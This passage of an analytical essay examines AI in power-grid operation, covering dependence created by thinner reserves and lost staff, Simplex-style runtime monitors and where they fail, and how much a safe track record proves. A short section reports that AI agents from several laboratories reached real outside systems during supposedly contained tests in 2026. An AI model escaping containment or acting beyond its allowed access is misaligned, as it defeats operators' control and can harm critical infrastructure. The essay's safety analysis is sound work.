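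Their account of competition applies less well to grid operators. In their model, companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to faster rivals. A household in Dallas can choose which company sells it electricity, but it can't choose another grid operator, and regulators can let an operator charge for extra staff or spare equipment. Power producers and software vendors do compete, so they face more of this pressure than grid operators do.

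Kulveit and colleagues say very little about infrastructure. In their most extreme scenario, an economy built around AI fails to maintain the infrastructure people need to survive, but they make no argument about how power grids adopt AI. The argument about grids doesn't depend on their larger conclusion, because a country could have fully accountable institutions and still be unable to run its grid without one supplier's model. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including theirs, over their mechanisms. Mechanisms are easier to specify for a grid, where the changes that create dependence are concrete: an operator runs with thinner margins, trains fewer people, retires older tools, or comes to rely on one vendor.

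### Thinner margins: a worked example

Operators keep generators in reserve because forecasts are sometimes wrong. Dalrymple reports that National Grid in the UK spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand, and that operators are cautious partly because they can't tell exactly how close they are to a blackout. He expects better forecasting to reduce the waste. The easiest way to save money with better forecasts is to hold less in reserve.

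A hypothetical grid has a load of 30,000 megawatts (MW). Its forecast has a standard error, a measure of the typical size of its mistakes, of 3% of load, or 900 MW. The operator holds reserves of three standard errors, or 2,700 MW. An AI forecast then cuts the standard error to 2%, so the same rule requires only 1,800 MW. After some good years, a 900 MW power station seems unnecessary, and its owner closes it. Later the operator finds a fault in the AI and goes back to the old forecast, which again requires 2,700 MW of reserves.

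| | Old forecast | AI forecast | Old forecast again, after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 900 MW (3%) | 600 MW (2%) | 900 MW (3%) |
| Reserve needed | 2,700 MW (9%) | 1,800 MW (6%) | 2,700 MW (9%) |
| Reserve available | 2,700 MW | 1,800 MW | 1,800 MW |
| Missing | none | none | 900 MW |

The remaining 1,800 MW now covers only two standard errors. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and load stays at 30 GW, demand would exceed the forecast by more than the reserve for about 200 hours a year, compared with about 12 hours before. The operator could avoid power cuts in some of those hours by importing electricity or paying large customers to use less, but it would rely on those emergency measures far more often.

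Timing makes the problem worse. Suppose the plant closes three years after the AI forecast goes live, and the fault appears only in weather with a one-in-ten chance of occurring each year. There is then about a 73% chance that the plant closes before anyone sees the fault, and a replacement could take years to build and connect.

The grid can also run short while the AI is still running and everyone still trusts it. The AI's 2% standard error is an average, and if it rises to 3% during an unusual cold spell, the operator needs the missing 900 MW that week.

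The shortfall would be smaller if the better forecast did not free the full 900 MW, and it might not, because operators also size reserves to cover the sudden loss of a large power station. It would also be smaller if the old forecast had improved in the meantime or a different AI model could take over. The operator could also pay the owner to keep the station in working order for ten years instead of three, which would raise the chance of seeing the rare weather before the closure from 27% to 65%. The dependence in this example comes from closing the station early, not from using the forecast by itself.

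### Staff, older tools and suppliers

Gradual adoption can also leave too few staff to work without AI. Imagine a control centre that receives 240 maintenance requests a day. Six engineers can each check 40. With an AI assistant each can check 80, so the centre needs only three, and over a few years it doesn't replace those who retire. If it then switches the assistant off, the remaining three can check only 120 requests a day, and the backlog grows by 120 a day. This would happen even if they were excellent engineers, and they may also be out of practice.

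The loss of older tools is harder to notice. An operator that adopts an AI forecast will probably keep the previous program for a while, but even an unused program needs data feeds, a licence and someone who understands it. Suppose staff stop updating it in the second year, and 3,000 MW of batteries connect to the grid over the next three. The old program would still start in the fifth year, but its forecasts would not account for those batteries. Such a fallback can pass an audit that covers only whether the software is installed.

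Some of this dependence would arise without AI. *The Promise and Peril of AI in the Power Grid* (Arciniegas Rueda, van Soest and Park, 2024) argues that future grids will need to process data faster and in larger volumes than human operators can alone. If this is right, an operator in 2035 could not return to the methods of 2025 even if it had kept all its programs and staff. Operators would probably depend on some advanced software whatever they decided about AI, which weakens the case for refusing AI to keep options open. It doesn't follow that they have to depend on one particular model.

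When a service relies on one vendor, that vendor's decisions can affect whether the service continues. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) examines this problem in finance. A bank's AI system can be accurate, fair and well documented, but the bank can still be in trouble if its only supplier changes the model or stops providing it. Shelby is also concerned about silent degradation, in which the model keeps answering on time and in the right format but its answers get worse, so monitoring that checks only for outages doesn't detect the problem.

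Grids are better protected than banks in one respect, because operators can compare a load forecast with the actual load within hours and soon see if its average accuracy has declined. If an assistant starts to overlook some conflicts between maintenance jobs, however, the problem doesn't show until two conflicting jobs go ahead together. CAISO's Genie is closer to this kind of assistant than to a load forecast.

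Shelby also describes a risk that no single company can see, because it arises when many companies build on the same few models. A grid operator that is 900 MW short usually asks its neighbours for power. If they use the same forecasting model and the same weather causes errors in its forecasts, they may be short at the same hour.

### Grids already depend on opaque software

A control-room engineer could reply that operators already depend on energy management systems whose code few of them could explain, because no team of dispatchers could estimate the state of a large network by hand. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC with seven partner agencies, notes that infrastructure companies have used machine learning and statistical models for many years. Conventional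 software can also fail in rare conditions, as PJM's dispatchers found in the 2022 windstorm. If dependence on opaque software were unacceptable in itself, operators would have to stop using most of their control-room systems.

The reply is correct that dependence can be safe. People depend on protective relays, and nobody proposes to remove them. It is also correct that much of the remedy is familiar. *Assured autonomy* (2025) observes that grid operators plan for adverse conditions rather than typical days, and that they already have telemetry, alarms and protection logic. Operators already analyze what would happen if they lost a transmission line, and they can do the same for an AI model.

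AI differs from older software most clearly in how engineers can check it. The software that estimates the state of a network solves an explicit equation, so an engineer who has never read the code can still test whether an answer satisfies the equation. Engineers have no comparable definition of the right answer when a learned model faces a situation outside its training data. This difference is one of degree, because an older statistical forecast also gets its behaviour from past data and can also fail in weather that the data doesn't include.

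Frequent replacement matters more to the argument because it slows operators' learning. Operators typically keep an energy management system for a decade or more, long enough to see it through several bad storms. If a vendor replaces a language model every year, each version has only a one-in-ten chance of encountering a condition that occurs once in ten years. Even after ten years with the product, the operator's staff would have at most one year of experience with any version.

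Operators already have some experience of depending on suppliers, since vendors have long sold control-room software. But software installed on an operator's own machines usually keeps running if the vendor goes bankrupt, while a vendor can change or withdraw a model it hosts. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, recommends that operators actively manage such dependencies, preserve fallback paths and keep AI's authority reversible where an error could be dangerous.

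These differences depend on the kind of model. For a small in-house model like ERCOT's battery forecaster, the engineer's reply largely succeeds, as long as nobody closes a power station because the model has performed well for a few years. The reply is much weaker for a language model that a vendor hosts and updates on its own schedule.

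## The case for fixed limits on what AI may control

Because AI models change often, some control engineers and industry commentators want the grid's safety to depend less on the model. They would let AI advise people, or let it act only within limits that simpler, verified equipment enforces.

Suppose an AI sets the output of a 10-megawatt battery, and the battery's own controller rejects any instruction above 4 megawatts because the local line can't carry more. The line never receives more than 4 megawatts from the battery, even if the AI is badly trained or its vendor replaces it overnight. A worse version would run the battery less profitably, but it wouldn't overload the line. The strongest argument for fixed limits is that if a limit holds whatever the AI does, engineers can show that the line is safe by examining the limit, and they don't have to start again when the model changes.

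The case for fixed limits applies only to the harms that a limit describes. For example, a utility might close a power station too early because it trusted an AI forecast that had performed well for three years. Fixed limits would not prevent this, because a forecast is not an instruction that equipment could refuse.

### The strict form and the moderate form

In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Tom Alrich, a consultant who writes about the security rules for the North American grid, argues that AI agents should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk power system. He says operators can't tell in advance whether an agent will disconnect a line in response to an emergency that doesn't exist. If it does, the supplier can't trace the error to a cause and remove it for good, so it may come back in a slightly different form. Alrich contrasts these agents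 with older expert systems, whose if-then rules a person could read.

Energy Central's post *AI and Critical Infrastructure* sets out four rules. An AI may only advise. If a deadline passes, it may not decide by itself, it may not object if the person does nothing, and company policy may not require anyone to accept its recommendation. Decisions that must be made in milliseconds stay with relays and similar devices that follow fixed rules.

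No relay or dispatcher provides the 100% certainty that Alrich also says the grid needs, so that standard is too strong. He makes a better point about repair. When a relay opens a breaker wrongly, engineers can usually find the bad setting and correct it, but with a language model they may only be able to forbid that one mistake. Marcus Fowler, who heads the security vendor Darktrace Federal, sees a similar concern in the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC. He told SC Media, for *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, that the guidance encourages caution about relying first on language models for safety decisions, which is well short of a ban.

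The moderate form allows automatic action within limits. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) would let a learned controller run physical equipment under a monitor, with a verified controller ready to take over. They write mainly about vehicles, drones and robots. They would let language models and other large general-purpose models interpret data and suggest plans, but not control equipment directly. Neither they nor Alrich would let a language model open a circuit breaker by itself, but Alrich's first rule would also exclude learned controllers.

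In *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, the columnist Dej Knuckey (2026) also prefers guardrails to a ban. Knuckey describes a demonstration in which an operator told an AI to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment but can't safely interrupt a heavy current. The system refused because a circuit breaker had to open first. Software had taken that rule from the utility's written procedures, without an engineer coding it. This saves work, but it is a weaker safeguard than a limit that engineers have verified, because if the software misses a rule, the system will allow what the rule forbids. Most of the people Knuckey quotes work for companies that sell such technology.

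### How the Simplex architecture works

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented it as a way to introduce new control software while the system is running, and demonstrated it on a process used in semiconductor manufacturing. Its original purpose was therefore close to the problem of new model versions. It has four parts:

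1. The complex controller performs best, but nobody can prove that it is safe. Here it is the AI.
2. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the equipment within its limits.
3. The monitor measures the state of the equipment at each step and calculates where the AI's next action could lead.
4. The switching rule gives control to the simple controller before the AI can cause a situation that the simple controller couldn't correct.

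Crenshaw (2008), summarising a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, describes the result as a system that combines the safety of one controller with the features of the other. In the traditional design, the simple controller stayed in charge permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for returning control to a neural network and a way to retrain it in the meantime.

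The switching rule depends on two sets of states. The safe set contains every state in which nothing exceeds its limit. The recoverable set contains only the safe states from which the simple controller could take over and keep the system safe from then on. A car at motorway speed ten metres from a wall is in the safe set because it hasn't crashed, but it is outside the recoverable set because its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. A monitor that waited until then would switch controllers too late.

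In a hypothetical example, an AI controls a battery at the end of a long distribution line. Discharging the battery raises the voltage there, which must not exceed 105% of its normal value. The monitor checks once a second and switches to the simple controller if

v + e + r × Δt + b > 105

Here v is the measured voltage and e is the largest meter error, 0.3 percentage points. r is the fastest rise any instruction to the battery could cause, 0.2 points per second, and Δt is the time until the next check, one second. b is how much further the voltage may rise after a switch before the simple controller stops it, 0.4 points. The monitor therefore has to switch once the measured voltage passes 105 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 104.1%.

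None of these terms describes the AI. The fastest possible rise depends on the battery and the line, so it stays the same when a new model version is installed. The drawback is that the AI can't use the last 0.9 points of the permitted range. A more accurate meter or more frequent checks would recover some of that range.

### Tests on simulated grids

Damare, Roy and colleagues built a full version for a microgrid, a small network that can run with or without the main grid (*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, 2022). A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar installation, with a conventional controller as backup. They defined the recoverable states with a barrier certificate, a function of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state. Its rate of change guarantees that if it starts positive, it stays positive under the conventional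 controller. At each step, the monitor predicts the function's next value and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. It switches to the conventional controller if the result is zero or less, or if the state is close to the edge of the range in which that error bound holds.

Damare and colleagues tested the monitor on a system with a normal voltage of 0.48 kilovolts and an upper limit of 0.4944. They first used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched at 0.4921 kilovolts on average, about three 3.2-millisecond steps before a violation, so most of the permitted range stayed usable. In ordinary runs the neural network never triggered a switch, and in the simplest set-up it reached the target voltage in 67.5 milliseconds, against 102.3 for the conventional controller. A search for the network's weaknesses found 19 inputs across three set-ups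 that caused violations without the monitor but not with it.

This is good evidence for the central claim, because the monitor stopped failures that ordinary runs had not revealed. The monitor is also much easier to examine than the AI. The neural network has 198,672 trainable parameters, while the certificate for the simplest set-up is a polynomial with 41 terms.

A monitor still needs accurate information about the grid. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested a program that simulates each proposed action on a model of a small transmission network before releasing it. A random generator, standing in for the language model, proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials. The program released none of them, while a simpler check that only confirmed each command's format released all 421. But Rafy points out that releasing none shows only that the program followed its own rules, because the same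 network model was also used to determine which actions counted as unsafe.

The program accepted 10% of unsafe actions when the lines could carry 5% less than the model assumed, and 30% when they could carry 20% less. This matters for weather-based line ratings. If one AI estimates what a line can carry and another loads the line up to that estimate, the second AI's limit is only as accurate as the first AI's estimate.

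Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied errors of this kind on a simulated distribution network with 26 solar installations. Of 1,654 requests to let some installations produce more power, about half would have pushed the voltage too high. With correct records, an ordinary check approved 3% of the unsafe requests. When the records placed an installation on the wrong phase (one of the three conductors that share the load), the check approved 42%. The AI and the check used the same wrong records, so their agreement was no evidence that a request was safe.

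Xia then improved the check so that it also read customers' smart meters and applied part of the requested change to see whether the voltage responded as predicted.

| Error in the operator's records | Unsafe requests approved by the ordinary check | Approved by the improved check |
|---|---|---|
| Solar unit listed on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Side line's impedance listed too low | 24% | 10% |
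| Inverter's voltage control listed as on when it is off | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator reported one step too low | 14% | 1% |

The improved check also rejected 22% of safe requests when the records were correct, compared with 3% for the ordinary check. Xia had placed every request close to the limit, so both kinds of mistake would probably be less common in normal use. The remaining 12% is still a concern. The improved check used the faulty records to choose which meters to read, so its evidence was not fully independent of them. Deliberate tampering with the data caused the ordinary check to fail far more often than these accidental errors did.

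### Combined actions, a changing grid and late switches

Limits on individual devices may not limit their combined effect. Suppose a second identical battery, with its own AI and monitor, connects at the same point on the hypothetical line, and both monitors still switch at 104.1%. If both batteries increase their output at full speed, the voltage rises by 0.4 points per second. A reading of 104.1% could mean a true voltage of 104.4%, which would be 104.8% by the next check. Both monitors would then switch, but the voltage would rise by another 0.8 points before the simple controllers stopped it, reaching 105.6% even though each AI had stayed within its own limit. With two batteries, the monitors need to switch at 103.5%.

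In a control room, two assistants might each ask to switch off one of a pair of parallel lines for maintenance. If the monitor checks both requests against the same snapshot of the grid, it will approve both because each check assumes the other line can carry the flow, and both lines could then be off at once. The monitor can avoid this by checking requests one at a time and updating its model of the grid between them. This is harder at the edges of the grid, where thousands of buildings and batteries have different owners and there may be no single monitor that covers them all. Rafy tested one action at a time, so those results don't cover sequences of actions.

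The second battery also shows why limits need revision when the grid changes. Damare and colleagues needed a separate certificate for each set-up, and the certificate grew from 41 terms to 67 and then 92 as they added a diesel generator and a battery. Even then, they covered the battery only while it was discharging. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures may also change how a system behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. A storm that damages several lines could therefore invalidate a limit when the operator most needs it. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) explores checking safety during operation instead of proving the simple controller safe beforehand. This could reduce reliance on old proofs, but the check would still have to predict how the damaged grid would respond.

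Fixed limits therefore move part of the problem of reviewing new versions from the AI to the monitor. This is still an improvement if the monitor is small and changes only when the grid does, but less of one if engineers have to revise the limits every month to keep up with new batteries and data centres.

A switch can also come too late. In the tests by Damare and colleagues, the monitor ran inside the simulator, while the neural network ran on a distant computer and its actions arrived one step late. If the monitor had been delayed as well, it would have lost about a third of its three-step margin.

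Switching quickly to a fallback helps only if the fallback is safe. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports simulations of line outages on a small grid. Without a check, the learned controller let the most heavily loaded line reach 121% of its limit on average. Adding a check that blocked actions it predicted to be unsafe lowered this only to 114%. The figure fell to 85% when Malik combined the check with a controller that chose from a short list of switching actions. The check alone probably did little because, by one of Malik's two descriptions, it replaced a blocked action with no action. If an outage has already overloaded a neighbouring line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. The evidence is weak, since this is a single-author preprint with placeholder text where its charts should be, and on a larger grid the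 unchecked controller did about as well as the full system. But grids do face this problem, because they can't simply stop as a train can.

Taking many systems off AI control at the same time could itself cause a problem. If a voltage dip led a thousand monitors to take batteries off AI control in the same second, the change in output could cause a new disturbance.

### Advice that leads a person past a limit

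Under the strict form, the person who receives the advice is the limit. Alrich thinks this is enough unless staff naively do whatever an AI tells them, but underestimates automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, which can affect experienced staff too. Rafy mentions this bias as one way repeated suggestions can make advice a safety matter. After checking forty sound recommendations, a dispatcher may check the next one less carefully.

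Alrich's rule that the AI may set no deadlines helps only partly, because after losing a line, operators usually have about half an hour to prepare the network for the next failure. He also argues that advice falls outside the grid's cybersecurity requirements because the AI itself has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes, but a dispatcher could act on the advice in two minutes.

The moderate form has a similar gap if the monitor checks only the AI's commands. The AI could recommend a switching action that the monitor would have blocked, and the dispatcher could carry it out. Operators could close this gap by sending human commands through the same check, with a recorded override for emergencies. Checking commands would not help if an assistant failed to mention that two maintenance jobs conflict, because there would be no command to block.

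### Instructions, isolation and enforced limits

In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories reached real outside systems during tests meant to be contained. These reportedly included a Medicare portal in Australia. None of the systems controlled a power grid, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an AI would misbehave in a control room. They do show that an instruction to stay inside a test environment works only if the agent follows it, so it is not an enforced limit. Isolation doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it fails if someone misconfigures it and leaves a route open.

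US agencies responded in October with two sets of voluntary guidance. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that one urges developers to strengthen the controls around test environments. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that the other lists ten practices for preparing for and handling incidents with rogue AI agents. Industrial networks already have a comparable method. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, explains in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that companies can divide a network into zones and block any traffic between zones that they haven't explicitly allowed. If the settings are correct, AI inside a control device then can't communicate outside its zone.

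In a simulation, Xia gave two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the improved check as a tool. When its use was voluntary, Haiku used it in 93% of trials and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all of them came from unsafe actions that the check had approved. A simple script that never used the check caused 72 violations when use was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, although the compulsory rule also blocked everything else the script proposed. Enforcement added little while the models cooperated, but an operator can't assume that the next version will cooperate as well.

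Limiting a battery's power is easier than isolating an AI agent. Isolating an agent requires closing every route out of a network, including routes nobody has thought of, while the battery's controller has to restrict only one quantity. Engineers can test a 4-megawatt limit by instructing the battery to deliver 5 megawatts, and they should repeat the test whenever the controller's software changes.

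## Does a safe record in limited use show that wider use is safe?

Fixed limits protect equipment from particular harms, but utilities will also judge the safety of most AI uses by experience. Suppose an assistant has made 3,000 recommendations in one control room without causing harm, and the company wants to install it in ten more. The record is evidence that the assistant is safe, but weaker evidence than it seems, and it is almost no evidence of how safe the assistant would be in conditions that the first control room never faced.

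### What 3,000 harmless recommendations can prove

Assume that every recommendation has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of n harmless recommendations in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, if n is above 30.

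After 3,000 harmless recommendations, the upper bound on the rate of harmful ones is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 further recommendations would include about 100 harmful ones. Ten tools that each make 200 recommendations a day would reach 100,000 in 50 days. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 harmless recommendations, which one such tool would need about four years to make.

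The figure of 100 is an upper bound. Someone who began by treating every possible harm rate as equally likely would expect about 33 harmful recommendations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% bound in later calculations out of caution can backfire. For example, suppose dispatchers make a harmful choice once in 2,000 decisions. A regulator who took 1 in 1,000 as the AI's actual rate would reject it, even though it might be safer than the dispatchers.

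A recommendation can also be wrong without doing harm. Suppose the assistant approves an eight-hour maintenance job that leaves the network unable to survive the loss of one particular line. Customers notice nothing unless that line fails during the job. If the line fails once a year on average, the chance of that is about 1 in 1,100. The assistant could make 100 mistakes like this and there would still be a 91% chance that none of them caused an outage. Engineers would learn much more by counting how often the network was left in an unsafe state than by counting blackouts.

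The dispatcher affects the record too. If the assistant gave bad advice twenty times and the dispatcher rejected it each time, the harmless record reflects the dispatcher's checking as well as the assistant's advice. It would be poor evidence that the assistant could safely act alone, or work with a dispatcher who has half as much time to check.

### Why rare emergencies break the calculation

The 3/n formula works only if past uses are independent of one another and representative of future ones. Grid emergencies violate both conditions.

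If only 1% of the 3,000 recommendations came during storms, the upper bound for storms is 3/30, or 10%. Even that is too low if all 30 came from the same storm, because they involved the same wind, the same damaged lines and perhaps the same faulty sensors. They are closer to one test than to thirty, and after one harmless test the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%. Another 10,000 recommendations on calm days would not lower the bound for storms.

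RAND worries about emergencies that an AI's training data represents poorly. These emergencies are usually rare in operating records too, so the AI may perform worst in the conditions for which the utility has the least evidence.

Wider use also brings new conditions. If an AI system runs safely on a grid in Arizona over a summer, that is weak evidence that it will be safe during an ice storm in Quebec. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that reliability describes a product in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no method for using reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

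### The classic limits on statistical proof

Engineers faced this problem with conventional software long before they faced it with AI. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which the acceptable probability of failure might be one in a billion over ten hours. One copy of such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

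Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the required testing enough to make it practical. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. As testing time grew almost twelvefold, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold, because testers find the frequent faults first.

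Systems that receive inputs infrequently are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day, and engineers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing fall to 1.3. A tool that plans the next day's generation is such a system. But the testing would require about 400 million days of inputs, and twenty years of a utility's records contain only about 7,300. The rest would have to come from a simulator, and someone would have to determine whether each of the 400 million answers was correct.

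Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for someone who has no other information about a system. If it has run without failure for a time t₀, and its failure rate is constant, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one year without failure, the chance of a second failure-free year is 50%, and the chance of nine more is 10%. If we count recommendations instead of time, an assistant that has made 3,000 harmless recommendations has about a 3% chance of making the next 100,000 without harm.

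By this formula, a regulator who wanted a 50% chance of a century without a serious failure would first need a century of failure-free use. The roughly 140 US transmission control rooms could together accumulate 100 years of use in under nine months, but only if all of them already had the AI. The regulator would therefore get the evidence only after the decision to allow wider use, and it would cover at most one winter.

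Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a vendor's track record could supply the missing evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A vendor whose last eight products all met their safety targets would have a 90% chance of meeting the target with the ninth, provided it resembled the others. Combining this evidence with a long test justifies more confidence than either would alone, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the improvement is not dramatic.

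These limits don't show that any system is unsafe. They matter most when someone cites a few years without failures as proof that an AI with direct control will almost never fail. They matter less for grid AI that only advises, because a utility may reasonably accept one bad maintenance recommendation in 10,000 if engineers review every recommendation.

### How cautious early use can build confidence

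In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose calculating how much further use the evidence can support now, allowing only that much, and then repeating the calculation with the longer record. This doesn't require proof at the start that a system will be safe for its whole life. Their example is self-driving vehicles, but they say the reasoning applies to the early use of any system.

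The method also uses what engineers learned before the trial from design reviews, simulations and other tests. In the simplest version, they must state how confident they are that the system contains no dangerous fault. The method then assumes the worst about the possibility that it does contain one.

Suppose engineers are 92% confident that a voltage controller has no dangerous fault, and it runs safely in one district for six months. They want to know about the next 30 district-months, which could mean five districts for six months each. The calculation has three steps:

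1. There was an 8% chance of a fault before the trial. The worst case is a fault rare enough to stay hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. Here, that is a fault with a 68% chance of staying hidden for six months.
2. The safe trial lowers the probability of such a fault from 8% to about 5.6%.
3. If the fault exists, it has about an 85% chance of appearing in the next 30 district-months. The overall chance of a mishap is therefore about 4.8%, so the engineers can be 95% confident that there won't be one.

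The table gives the prior confidence that Bishop and colleagues' method requires for other lengths of use. The last column gives the results of Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the same cases.

| Further use, as a multiple of safe use so far | Prior confidence needed to be 95% confident of no mishap | Chance of no mishap with no prior information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 83% |
| 1 | 82% | 50% |
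| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 93% | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% |

For a short extension, the safe record provides much of the confidence engineers need. For an extension to 100 times as much use, they need almost 95% confidence before the trial begins, so the trial adds almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not create evidence from nothing.

A growing rollout reaches its limit on further use sooner. If new districts adopt the controller at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time. An allowance of five times the past use then lasts √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as the rollout has already lasted. Bishop and colleagues simulated a fleet of five vehicles that ran for two years before ten new ones began to arrive each month. The period for which they could be 95% confident of no mishaps fell to 10 months. When they added only three vehicles a month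 for the first year, it never fell below 15.4 months. A utility could similarly pace its rollout so that it always has time to stop and investigate before it exceeds the amount of use its safety record supports.

The method depends on several assumptions. The system, the way people use it and the mix of situations must all stay the same. An update may therefore restart the count, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer record to predict winter. The record must also contain no mishaps, because a single one would destroy the confidence built up. Finally, being 92% confident that a system has no dangerous fault requires real grounds.

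Those grounds are easiest to find for simple equipment. Bishop and colleagues think high confidence could be plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle with a limited task in a controlled place, such as a truck in a mine, but they don't expect it for a self-driving car on public roads. By the same reasoning, high confidence is more plausible for a battery controller behind a verified power limit than for a language model that advises dispatchers on whatever comes up. For complex systems, engineers can claim instead that the failure rate is below some small value. But they then can't predict a rate lower than that value, however long the safe record becomes, unless they find new evidence to justify a lower one.

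Even expert confidence may be misplaced. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of badly wrong safety assessments. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a set of slides on the same work, says that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare are often wrong. A utility that uses the method should therefore have someone other than the vendor set the starting figure, and should check how the answer changes if that figure is 80% instead of 92%. In the voltage controller example, that change would cut the justified period from 30 district-months to less than six.

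### RAND's simulation of spreading adoption

Wider use could also change the grid, because each AI's actions affect the conditions the others face. Tapia and colleagues explored this in the RAND simulation on which they based their warning that early successes could hide later problems.

The researchers adapted an existing model in which two types of operator play a game. Generators decide how much power to produce and try to keep their costs down. Load aggregators, companies that manage electricity use for groups of customers, decide how much load to take on and earn revenue from it. Every operator pays a heavy penalty if total supply and demand don't match. The score for the whole system is the benefit from consumption minus the cost of generation and the penalty for any mismatch.

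At each step, the program randomly cuts off some operators' communications and selects one operator to reconsider its choice. The probability that this operator picks a given option is proportional to exp(T × u), where u is the option's payoff and the setting T controls how strongly the operator favours the best option. The operator is therefore likely to pick a good option but occasionally picks a poor one.

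Tapia and colleagues gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each type, and in separate tests to operators of only one type. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. They represented AI in four ways and tested each separately:

| What AI gave an operator | How the model represented it | Result as adoption spread |
|---|---|---|
| A wider choice of actions | Operators with AI could choose any option, and others only options close to their current one | More runs drifted to a much worse stable outcome |
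| Faster decisions | The program selected operators with AI more often | Runs settled at a stable outcome |
| Better communications | Operators with AI were half as likely to be cut off | Runs settled at a stable outcome |
| Better decisions | A higher T made the best option more likely | Runs settled at a stable outcome |

When only a few operators had a wider choice, the system's score rose towards its best level and mostly stayed there. When more operators had it, the score rose faster, but a growing number of runs then fell to the worse outcome. Tapia and colleagues attribute these falls to the size of the mistakes. An operator that can choose any output will occasionally make a very large bad change. The next operator may be of the wrong type to correct it, may be allowed only a small adjustment, or may make another mistake. Operators with few options steady the system because their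 mistakes are small and others can easily offset them.

When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI-enabled operators to options near their current one, the drift disappeared. But the final score still fell short of the best possible level. The shortfall was about 60 times the average shortfall with one or three AI-enabled operators of each type, though only about a fifth of the shortfall in the bad outcome.

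The simulation illustrates how a trial with three adopters could succeed and a rollout to twelve could fail, even if no individual AI got worse. It is weak evidence that this would happen on a real grid, because it represents AI only as a change in the model's parameters. In the test that produced the drift, operators with AI kept the full range of choices that everyone had in the original model, while operators without AI lost most of theirs. The result is therefore about having a wide or narrow range of choices, whether or not AI is involved. An actual AI might combine a wider range of choices with fewer bad decisions, but Tapia and colleagues changed one capability at a time.

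They also could not fully reproduce the original model's results. Their version had a best outcome near zero that the original study had not found, and the drift is a fall from that outcome. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it describes one important chart as representing three adopters of each type in one place and six in another, so it is unclear where the drift begins. According to RAND's popular summary, operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but the model does not represent understanding and only gives those operators fewer options.

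Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority able to coordinate several operators might have restored the better outcome. PJM and ERCOT have such authority over large power stations but much less over thousands of home batteries and buildings. If the effect is real, it is more likely to occur among those batteries and buildings.

### When many utilities use the same model

AI systems can also fail at the same time without affecting one another. For example, if neighbouring utilities use the same forecasting model, the same weather can cause errors in all their forecasts.

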